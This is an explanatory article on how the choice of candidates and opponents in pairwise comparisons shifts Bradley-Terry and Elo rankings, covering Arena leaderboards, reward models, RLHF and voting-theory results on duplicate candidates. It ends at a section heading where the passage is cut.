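# How the Choice of Candidates and Opponents Changes Which AI Behavior Wins a Comparison

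## How do pairwise comparisons produce a winner?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two things is better. Companies and researchers collect millions of these judgments to evaluate and train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A statistical method turns the judgments into one score for each *candidate*, which can be a single answer to a prompt or a whole model, and the candidate with the highest score wins. Besides the candidate's own quality, the score can depend on the *comparison set*, meaning all the candidates and how often each pair is compared. The winner can therefore change even if nobody changes their mind about any two answers.

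### Why people compare instead of grading

A request for a wedding speech, unlike a multiple-choice question, has no answer key. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can write down rules for it. Scores on an absolute scale are also hard to compare across people, because one person's 7 out of 10 can be another's 9. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, thought a large crowd was unlikely to follow one grading rubric, so they asked only which of two answers was better.

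Their website, opened in 2023 by the research organization LMSYS and now called Arena, is the best-known public leaderboard of this kind. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The platform picks the two models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, and it changes how often it picks each one as models come and go. The text leaderboard Arena (2026) published on November 22 ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. One specialist version, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about the scientific literature.

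Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Agreement varies with the subject. On SciArena's questions, the best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as models are added. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used 750 prompts and 22 models, which required 173,250 judgments per judge to compare every pair, but only 16,500 to compare each model with a single fixed opponent, the *anchor*.

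Comparisons also steer training. There the candidates are individual answers, and the resulting scores decide which kinds of answer a model learns to give.

### From votes to scores

The obvious method is to count wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the standard objection: a raw count values a win over a weak opponent as highly as a win over a strong one, so it is fair only if every model plays every other. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving each candidate one score and tying the scores to win probabilities. If A has score a and B has score b, then

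P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Statisticians can't observe the scores directly, so they estimate them by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With two candidates, you can calculate the gap between the scores by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the best estimate is the gap that predicts a 64% win rate, which is ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With hundreds of models, a computer estimates the scores using logistic regression. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The estimate is the same whether individual voters waver between A and B or 64% of them always prefer A and the rest always prefer B.

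Leaderboards usually multiply scores like 0.575 by about 174 and add a constant, which puts them on the scale used for chess ratings. On that scale, a candidate rated d points above its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-rated candidate wins |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The first row shows the gap between first and second place on Arena's November leaderboard, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520.

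Because score gaps add up, the Bradley-Terry model can also predict results for pairs that were never compared, which greatly reduces the number of votes needed. If A scores 100 points above B, and B scores 100 above C, the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) summarizes 2024 experiments by Liusie and colleagues. Win counts and Bradley-Terry scores performed almost identically when every pair had been compared, and Bradley-Terry did slightly better when only some had. But the 76% figure assumes that the gaps add up, which may not hold for real preferences.

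### Elo ratings, and why leaderboards moved away from them

Arena's first scores came from a relative of this method, the *Elo rating*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Elo uses the same formula for win probabilities but updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the operator chooses the constant K. With K = 32, a player rated 100 points above the opponent gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

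The order of the games therefore matters. Suppose two models start at 1400, play each other twice and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1416 and the loser drops to 1384. The second result counts as a mild upset, so it moves the ratings by slightly more than 16 points, and the model that won last finishes about 3 points ahead. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) lists insensitivity to match order among the properties that language model ratings should have.

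In chess, the dependence on order is partly deliberate, because players improve and recent games better reflect their current skill. The December 2023 LMSYS post *Chatbot Arena* explained that this reasoning fails for a leaderboard because most models stay the same after release and the operator has every vote, so it can fit them all at once. LMSYS had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders to steady the ratings, and it replaced this procedure with a Bradley-Terry fit. The rankings hardly changed, but the confidence intervals improved, becoming properly wider for new models with few votes. Arena still uses Bradley-Terry, though people often call its scores "Elo".

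### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the same formula to work in training. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks one of two as better, which yields a *preference pair*. Engineers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, slightly simplified, the training minimizes the sum over all preference pairs of

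log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, so this is again maximum likelihood. A leaderboard stores one number per model, but a reward model has to compute scores from text, including for answers that nobody has compared.

In the last step, the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. With β = 10, a score gap of just 0.5 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 148, so a small scoring error can cause a large change in behavior.

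Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula to express an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under the starting model, and uses that reward in the same Bradley-Terry loss.

### Different ideas of the best candidate

Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 55 rank three answers in the order A, B, C; 40 rank them B, C, A; and 5 rank them C, B, A. Then 55 prefer A to B, 55 prefer A to C, and 95 prefer B to C.

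A candidate's *average win rate* is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the comparison set. Voting theorists call this the Borda score. B beats A 45% of the time and C 95% of the time, for an average of 70%. A averages 55% and C averages 25%, so B has the highest average win rate. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in head-to-head comparisons. Here that is A, which beats both B and C 55% of the time.

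If C is removed, A beats B by 55 to 45 and wins on either definition. B had led because the comparison included C, which it beat easily. This matters in practice because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks candidates in order of average win rate when all pairs meet equally often.

Some sets have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called *intransitivity*. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

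### What goes into a comparison set

Someone has to choose the candidates, which are the *roster* of models on a leaderboard or the answers engineers generate for a training dataset. A *clone* is an exact copy of a candidate already in the set, and a *near-duplicate* is so close to another candidate that every judge values the two almost equally. Halpern and colleagues observe that near-duplicates arise naturally in generated text, because a model's answers to one prompt tend to express a few ideas in many wordings. The number of near-duplicates depends partly on the *sampling temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more varied when it is higher.

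A model's score may also depend on which opponents it faces. In 2023, LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201, while the June version that replaced it scored only about 1152. One explanation LMSYS considered was that the March version had left the site before several newer models were added, so it had never faced them. LMSYS brought the March version back, and its results still held up after 1,000 new votes.

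Some pairs are also compared more often than others. Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on models of similar strength, where the order was least certain, and then weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn. The models are therefore scored as if every pair had been compared equally often. The weighting corrects for unequal comparison rates, but not for the choice of which models to include.

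### When the comparison set affects the scores

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and votes are unlimited, none of these choices affects the scores, as long as the votes link all the candidates, directly or through others. Over many votes, the model fits a pair best when its predicted win probability equals the true one. The true scores achieve this for every pair at once, so they remain the best fit regardless of which pairs receive most of the votes or how many copies of a candidate are present.

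The argument fails if the Bradley-Terry model is *misspecified*, meaning that no choice of scores reproduces the true win probabilities. A cycle causes this, but the 100 annotators above show that it can also happen without one. Matching their votes on A and B requires scoring A 35 points above B, and matching their votes on B and C requires scoring B about 510 points above C. A should then beat C 96% of the time, but it actually does so 55% of the time. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise. When each pair is compared equally often, they place B about 77 points above A, although most annotators prefer A. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change that gap.

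Real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), Tang, Wang and Jin tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Arena votes on 129 language models. If the model were correct, the scores alone would give the best possible predictions, so they checked whether extra information improved them. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, with a p-value of about 0.001 for Arena. The departure in Arena's votes seems small on average, since a method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair predicted the votes no better than plain Elo. Small errors can still decide first place when the leader's advantage is 51 to 49. Chiang and colleagues compute Arena's confidence intervals with a method, based on results by Peter Huber and Halbert White, that stays valid in large samples even when votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. However,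 those intervals are for the compromise score from a particular comparison set.

A separate problem is that scores based on few votes are imprecise, even if the Bradley-Terry model is perfect. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. Yet a developer free to publish only the better result would have gained four places. More votes shrink these margins. In September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5, based on 27,189 votes.

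The two problems can look alike in the data. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most of the inconsistencies researchers find in AI judges, including cycles, come from candidates of nearly equal strength, where the Bradley-Terry model itself makes them likely. A cycle among three such candidates is therefore weak evidence of misspecification after a few dozen votes, but it is much harder to attribute to chance if it persists after many thousands.

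## Why does a Bradley-Terry score depend on what else was compared?

When no set of scores reproduces the true win probabilities, a Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate them, and it provably ranks candidates by average win rate. That rate depends on a candidate's opponents, so whoever chooses the opponents has some control over which candidate comes first.

### The fit ranks candidates by average win rate

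Suppose a platform draws both candidates in each comparison at random from one comparison set, in which candidate z has share q(z). Let P(y, z) be the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to z, and count a candidate's meetings with itself as ties. The average win rate of y is then

W(y) = Σ q(z) P(y, z)

where the sum runs over every z in the set. Let r(y) be the score of y, and write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). With unlimited votes, maximum likelihood chooses the scores that minimize

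L = −Σ q(y) q(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

over all ordered pairs. The theorem says that r(y) is greater than r(z) exactly when W(y) is greater than W(z).

To prove it, raise the score of y slightly and see how L changes. Only the comparisons that involve y respond. For each opponent, the change is proportional to the predicted win rate minus the true one, which gives

slope of L = q(y) × Σ q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

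At the minimum, every candidate's slope is zero. Dividing by q(y) and rearranging gives

W(y) = Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

So the best scores predict every candidate's average win rate exactly, even if they get every single matchup wrong.

Let f(t) = Σ q(z) σ(t − r(z)), the average win rate that the model predicts for a candidate with score t. Each term rises with t, so f does too. All candidates face the same opponents, so f is the same function for each of them, and the previous equation becomes W(y) = f(r(y)). A candidate with a higher average win rate therefore always has a higher score, which completes the proof.

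The survey by Halpern and colleagues traces this result to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, which contains the equation for W(y). Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the ranking is right anyway. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form, as a link between Zermelo's method and Borda voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to reward models. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, also uses it, and includes a proof that its average win rates and Elo-style scores must give the same order.

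### What the theorem requires

A minimum has to exist. If one candidate wins every vote, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best score is infinite. Engineers usually prevent this by adding a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², for large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that, when judges compare all pairs equally often, the penalized scores satisfy

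W(y) = λ r(y) + predicted average win rate of y

The right-hand side still rises with r(y), so the order is the same.

The candidates also have to face the same mix of opponents. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the theorem for leaderboards and warns that it may fail when some pairs meet more often than others. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time and do at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never meet. Player 2 plays only player 4 and player 1, who beats everyone 99% of the time, while player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest player.

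With unlimited games, the fit puts player 3 about 640 chess-scale points above player 2. The scores also don't follow the win rates in the games played. Player 4 won 40.5% of its games and player 2 won 35.5%, yet player 2 has the higher score. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and computed confidence intervals the way Arena did, the intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart. The intervals measured sampling error, so they couldn't be used to detect that the order was wrong. Arena weights votes to address this problem.

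Finally, every candidate needs a score that the fit can adjust freely. A leaderboard meets this condition, but a reward model doesn't, because one network computes all its scores.

### Adding copies of a losing candidate can change the winner

Even when all these conditions hold, adding copies of a losing candidate can change the winner. Suppose judges rank three answers as follows.

| Share of judges | Ranking, best to worst |
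|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 25% | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 5% | C, A, B |

If we add up the groups, A beats B with 60% of the votes (30 + 25 + 5) and C with 55% (30 + 25), while B beats C with 70% (30 + 40). A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others.

With one copy of each answer and no self-comparisons, A comes first with an average win rate of (60 + 55)/2 = 57.5%, ahead of B at (40 + 70)/2 = 55% and C at (45 + 30)/2 = 37.5%. Adding a clone of C changes A's average to (60 + 55 + 55)/3 = 56.7% and B's to (40 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60%. B now comes first, although no judge has changed their mind and the new answer is identical to the one that came last.

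The general rule is easier to see with self-comparisons counted as ties, as in the theorem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the Borda score this way, giving a candidate half a win for the share of the set that it occupies itself. With one entry per candidate, both conventions give the same order, but when candidates have unequal shares only this one is guaranteed to match the fit. If A, B and C have shares a, b and c, then

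W(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.55c

W(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.7c

W(A) − W(B) = 0.1(a + b) − 0.15c = 0.1 − 0.25c

The last step uses a + b = 1 − c. B overtakes A when C's share exceeds 40%. The gap between A and B does not depend on how they divide the remaining share.

In the next table, A and B have equal shares and only C's share varies. The last column shows A's lead over B in the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, on the chess-like scale.

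| C's share | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 55% | 45% | +70 |
| 33% (one of each) | 55% | 53.3% | +12 |
| 40% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 50% (one added clone of C) | 55% | 57.5% | −18 |
| Almost 100% | 55% | 70% | −112 |

Only the first row matches the direct votes between A and B, since A's 70-point lead there predicts the 60% that A gets. With one of each, the fit predicts that A beats B 51.7% of the time. Adding the clone lowers this to 47.4%, which puts B ahead of A even though A remains the Condorcet winner in every row. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore lacks independence of clones, which requires that adding copies of a candidate not change the outcome for the others.

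Collecting more votes on A and B might not help. If the platform still weights all pairs equally, as the theorem assumes, the extra votes make the 60% figure more precise but don't increase its influence on the scores.

### Why disagreement among judges matters

Every judge in the example has a consistent ranking, so the problem comes from pooling the rankings. Where each group places C shows how this happens.

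The judges who rank the answers A, B, C prefer both A and B to C, so their votes on C help A and B equally. The 5% who put C first hurt A and B equally. The remaining judges put C between A and B. For the 40% who rank the answers B, C, A, B beats C and A loses to it, so their comparisons with C favor B. Those of the 25% who rank them A, C, B favor A. Overall, comparisons with C favor B by 15 percentage points, while direct comparisons favor A by 20 points, 60% to 40%. Which difference has more influence on the result depends on the share of comparisons that include C.

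Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that shows the same dependence for any number of candidates. A candidate's Borda score equals its average percentile, which is the fraction of the comparison set that a judge values less than the candidate, averaged over judges. A percentile depends on what else is in the group. If a judge ranks the answers B, C, A, then adding copies of C moves B and A further apart on that judge's percentile scale, although the judge likes them as much as before.

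This can't happen if all judges follow a single Bradley-Terry model, even a noisy one. If A's true score is higher than B's, then A's probability of beating any opponent z, σ(r(A) − r(z)), is higher than B's, σ(r(B) − r(z)). A therefore has the higher average win rate whenever both face the same mix of opponents. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 70% of its comparisons with C. A Bradley-Terry model with those two rates would predict that A wins 78% of its comparisons with C, but A wins only 55%, which is lower than B's rate against C.

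Tang and colleagues show that, given unlimited games and uniform matchmaking, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the true order under a weaker condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. The sizes of the gaps can still be wrong. The condition requires that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The usual winner of a head-to-head matchup then does at least as well as the loser against every third candidate. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C more than half the time. The example satisfies that, so ruling out majority cycles is not enough to protect the ranking.

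Disagreement between judges is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. The instructions given to annotators are another. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and another on the combined data, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

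The researchers also trained a version of the reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, and used it to estimate how much of the variation in scores the text of the answers could explain. The estimate was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This shows that a widely used dataset contains the kind of conflict that makes it possible for added candidates to change a score, though the researchers didn't vary the comparison set to measure that effect.

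### Training on majority labels

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent AI developers ask several annotators about each pair and train only on the majority's choice, which treats a 55 to 45 split like a unanimous vote. They also note that this changes the voting rule. Every win rate in the data becomes 0% or 100%, so ranking candidates by average win rate means ranking them by how many opponents they beat, which is called the *Copeland rule*.

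In the example, A now beats both opponents, B beats only C, and C beats nobody. A stays first however many copies of C we add to the set. A Condorcet winner always comes first under the Copeland rule because it beats every opponent.

When there is no Condorcet winner, adding a copy of a candidate can again change the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so each has one win. If a copy of C is added, B has two wins, A still has one, and C and its copy each have one and a half, counting their tie with each other as half a win. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so a candidate that wins many matchups 51 to 49 can outrank one that loses a single matchup 49 to 51 and wins all the rest 95 to 5.

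A Bradley-Terry fit on a single pair agrees with the majority, so a developer who checks the method only on isolated pairs would miss the difference between the two kinds of label. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) separates the single-pair case from the case with more candidates. If a share η of judges prefers A to B and there are no other candidates, the best-fitting score gap is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η exceeds one half. When the scores must also fit comparisons with other candidates, they follow the Borda ranking.

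### From scores to behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these scores to change what a model writes. In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), where β sets the strength of training, and then rescales. That factor rises with r(y), so the higher an answer's average win rate, the more training raises its probability relative to other answers.

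Often the starting model also writes the answers that annotators compare. Answers then appear in the comparison set in the same proportions as in the model's output, so W(y) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from that model. Halpern and colleagues call this the base-policy-weighted Borda score. The answers that do best against the model's typical answers get the largest boost. They won't necessarily become the most common, because an answer that starts out rare enough can become a hundred times more likely and still be rare.

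If a starting model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each and is trained with β = 10 on comparisons among its own answers, A's fitted score is 0.068 higher than B's. The trained model then produces A 66% of the time, B 34% and C less than 1%. If the starting model instead gives C half the time and A and B a quarter each, with the same judges, B's score is 0.103 higher than A's. The trained model then produces B 73% of the time, A 26% and C less than 1%. C's frequency before training determines whether A or B becomes the most common answer, even though C nearly disappears in both cases.

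Setting β = 1 would produce a smaller shift, with the second model producing B only about 1.1 times as often as A.

### How far do real comparisons depart from the model?

The examples so far use invented percentages. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight real datasets and rejected it on all of them, but a statistical test on more than a million votes can detect departures too small to matter. The test they used for chess and tennis did not reject Bradley-Terry on the Arena data, so they designed another that could detect effects specific to a matchup, such as one AI model doing unexpectedly well against another. This second test gave a p-value of 0.001, and a further test, which allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, gave one below 10^−10.

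Prediction error is a better guide to the size of the effect. Tang and colleagues measured it by log loss, on which coin-flip predictions score 0.693 and lower is better. On the Arena votes, Elo scored 0.6607 and a table with a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. This is weaker evidence for Elo than it looks, because the table has to estimate 8,256 separate rates, one for each pair of the 129 models. The researchers split each method's loss into the error that would remain with the best possible settings and the error added by having to learn those settings from the data. Simple methods add little error of the second kind, so they can predict better on small datasets even when their assumptions are wrong. In Renju, a board game whose players averaged about 50 games each, Elo scored 0.604 and the table 0.669.

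Arena's models averaged more than 23,000 comparisons each, so error from limited data should matter less. The more informative test on Arena's data used a method that gives each model eight numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. Tang and colleagues found that even this method's best possible fit was barely better than the best Bradley-Terry fit. In the A, B, C example, the Bradley-Terry compromise adds about 0.014 to the log loss over predicting the true percentages. Arena's votes as a whole probably depart from Bradley-Terry by much less than that.

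This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, log loss is an average over all votes, most of which don't affect which model ranks first, so a departure from the Bradley-Terry model that affects only a few leading models would hardly change it. Second, Arena doesn't pair its models uniformly. The strengths of the two models in a comparison had a correlation of 0.37, so without the reweighting described earlier, the scores wouldn't necessarily follow average win rates.

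Other kinds of competition depart from the Bradley-Terry model far more. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a more flexible model to professional matches of the video game StarCraft II. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70% of the triplets of players violated strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that one player usually beats another but does no better against a third, as in the A, B, C example. This percentage is an estimate from the fitted model and includes tiny violations along with large ones. StarCraft players also choose strategies to counter a particular opponent's, while a chatbot answering a prompt on Arena doesn't know which model it is up against. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to language models, though it shows how little a single score may capture.

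Comparing every pair equally often doesn't solve the problem. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain why in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. Any table of log-odds divides into a part that comes from differences in scores and a cyclical part. If judges reported how much better one candidate was, a simple fit could recover the score part exactly with equal numbers of comparisons per pair. When votes record only who won, the logistic curve distorts the percentages before the fit, and the cyclical part affects the scores. The A, B, C example has a cyclical part even though its majorities form no cycle.

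### When is the fit good enough?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the most useful condition under which the comparison set can't change the ranking. Each judge's opinion of an answer can be written as the population's average opinion plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer, then, for most ordinary distributions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by average opinion, because the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their averages.

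This describes careless or tired annotators reasonably well, but not annotators who disagree about something in particular. If some object to refusals and others welcome them, the deviations are larger for refusals than for other answers. Near-duplicates also violate the independence requirement, because someone who dislikes an answer will usually dislike a paraphrase of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a case where the condition fails, using answers numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge values an answer below 0.8 at exactly its number, but half of the judges value an answer above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. An answer's average value therefore still equals its number. The fitted scores instead followed the Borda ranking, which orders answers by how often they beat a random opponent. An answer at 0.79 wins about 89% of the time, while the answer at 1,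 which has the highest average value, wins only 55%.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the score is for. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability, and a company might well prefer an answer that everybody finds decent to one that half its customers hate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a similar result as a defect. If two of five people rank three colors red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green, then red gets 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although most people's favorite is blue. Red can be defended as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but only if green belongs in the comparison. Without green, blue wins 3 to 2, even though nobody's view of red has changed. An operator who wants a compromise candidate still needs a reason for choosing one set of alternatives over another.

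In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training on human feedback works well in practice despite violating so many of voting theory's requirements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that the method respects majorities and selects Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This makes sense for the recorded labels, because a single vote on each pair can't be split and the fit counts wins as the Copeland rule does. But one vote is weak evidence of what a population prefers. In the A, B, C example, a randomly chosen judge prefers C to A 45% of the time, so a single vote on that pair will often go against the majority.

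Votes alone don't contain enough information to replace a voting rule with a direct estimate of the average opinion. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover judges' average scores, even when there are only two judges and two answers and each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose one judge scores A 5 points above B on the model's own scale and the other scores it 1 point below. On average they pick A 63.1% of the time. If the first judge's gap were 10 instead of 5, the figure would be 63.4%, even though the average gap would more than double, from 2 to 4.5. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single model serves several types of user best if it maximizes their average reward, but that training it to do so requires information about which annotators gave which labels.

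Reward models can't set each answer's score independently. When scores can be set independently, the fit gives a higher score to any answer that every judge prefers to another. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that compute scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features, and shows that these models can't reproduce the Borda ranking in general. It also describes cases where they rank two answers in the opposite order to a unanimous vote. Changing a weight to fit one comparison changes other answers' scores too, so the best overall fit may put the unanimous pair in the wrong order. Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, but they also share parameters across answers. The result therefore explains why the comparison set matters to a reward model, though it doesn't predict exactly how the scores will change.

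## What does voting theory say about duplicate candidates?

Since the 1980s, voting theorists have had a precise test of whether adding copies of a candidate can change who wins. The Borda rule fails this test. A Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking as the Borda rule, so copies can change its winner too.

### Tideman's criterion

When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, as a third candidate. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte had not run and her supporters had all voted for Michelle, Michelle would have won 23 to 13. Tideman uses this episode to introduce a test for voting rules in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987).

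Suppose every voter ranks the candidates. A *set of clones* is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, where no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with one. Voters can rank the members in any order relative to each other. The definition covers exact copies, as well as two candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other with the same one ahead.

A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one member of a set of clones changes neither which outside candidates win nor whether any member of the set wins. Which member wins may change. The criterion applies only to who wins, so a rule can satisfy it even if the removal reorders the candidates lower down.

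### Copies can hurt or help

Under *plurality* voting, each voter names one favorite and the candidate with the most votes wins. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, A wins. But if a copy of A enters and appeals equally to the same voters, the two copies get 30% each and B wins with 40%.

The Borda rule can produce the opposite effect. Suppose again that 60% prefer A to B, and that everyone ranks a slightly worse copy, B′, just below B. A beats B and B′ 60% of the time each, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4 and it overtakes A. Tideman reports that Borda justified the rule by arguing that each candidate a voter ranks below another should add equally to the estimate of the higher-ranked candidate's merit. Beating B′ therefore adds as much to B's score as beating a serious rival would, although it is almost no evidence of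 B's merit.

### Which rules pass?

| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Independent of clones? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | No | Copies divide their supporters' votes |
| Borda | Highest average win rate | No | Each copy is another opponent to beat or lose to |
| Copeland | Most opponents beaten by a majority | No | Beating a candidate with copies counts several times |
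| Instant runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | Yes | An eliminated copy's votes go to the remaining copies |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majority results from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes, with the right tie-breaking | Copies have the same results against outsiders, and the rule doesn't count how many there are |
| Schulze | Compares chains of majority wins by their weakest link | Yes | A copy can't create a stronger chain between two outsiders |

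Instant runoff fixes the plurality example. With 30% for each copy of A and 40% for B, it eliminates one copy and transfers its votes to the other, so A wins 60 to 40. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer studied the broader family of rules that repeatedly score the candidates by their positions in the rankings and eliminate the lowest. They proved that the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one winner, is the only such rule that satisfies a form of independence of clones.

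Two voting rules can both be unaffected by duplicate candidates and still elect different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. C beats A by 15 votes to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, so B wins. Instant runoff elects A. Borda elects C, which has the most pairwise votes in total. If we add an exact copy of C and count the comparison between the copies as a tie, C's total rises from 25 to 36.5 and B's from 24 to 37, so Borda elects B instead. Ranked pairs still elects B, and instant runoff still elects A.

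Tideman's 1987 paper proposed ranked pairs and proved that it was independent of clones when no head-to-head contest was tied and no two majorities were the same size, except where clones made them equal. It left open what happens with other ties. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) then gave a counterexample with seven candidates and nine voters, in which one candidate could win only if a clone of another was present. Many of the majorities were the same size, and the clone allowed them to be processed in an order that was otherwise impossible. Using one voter's ranking to break all ties solves the problem. Such ties are rare with thousands of votes but common with nine judges.

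The number of clones can matter too. The *minimax* rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Tideman showed that it is unaffected by pairs of clones but can be affected by sets of three. In an example with 27 voters, three clones each beat a fourth candidate by 3 votes but form a cycle among themselves, with majorities of 5, 9 and 13. The fourth candidate wins because each clone loses to another clone by more than 3 votes.

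### Cloning as manipulation

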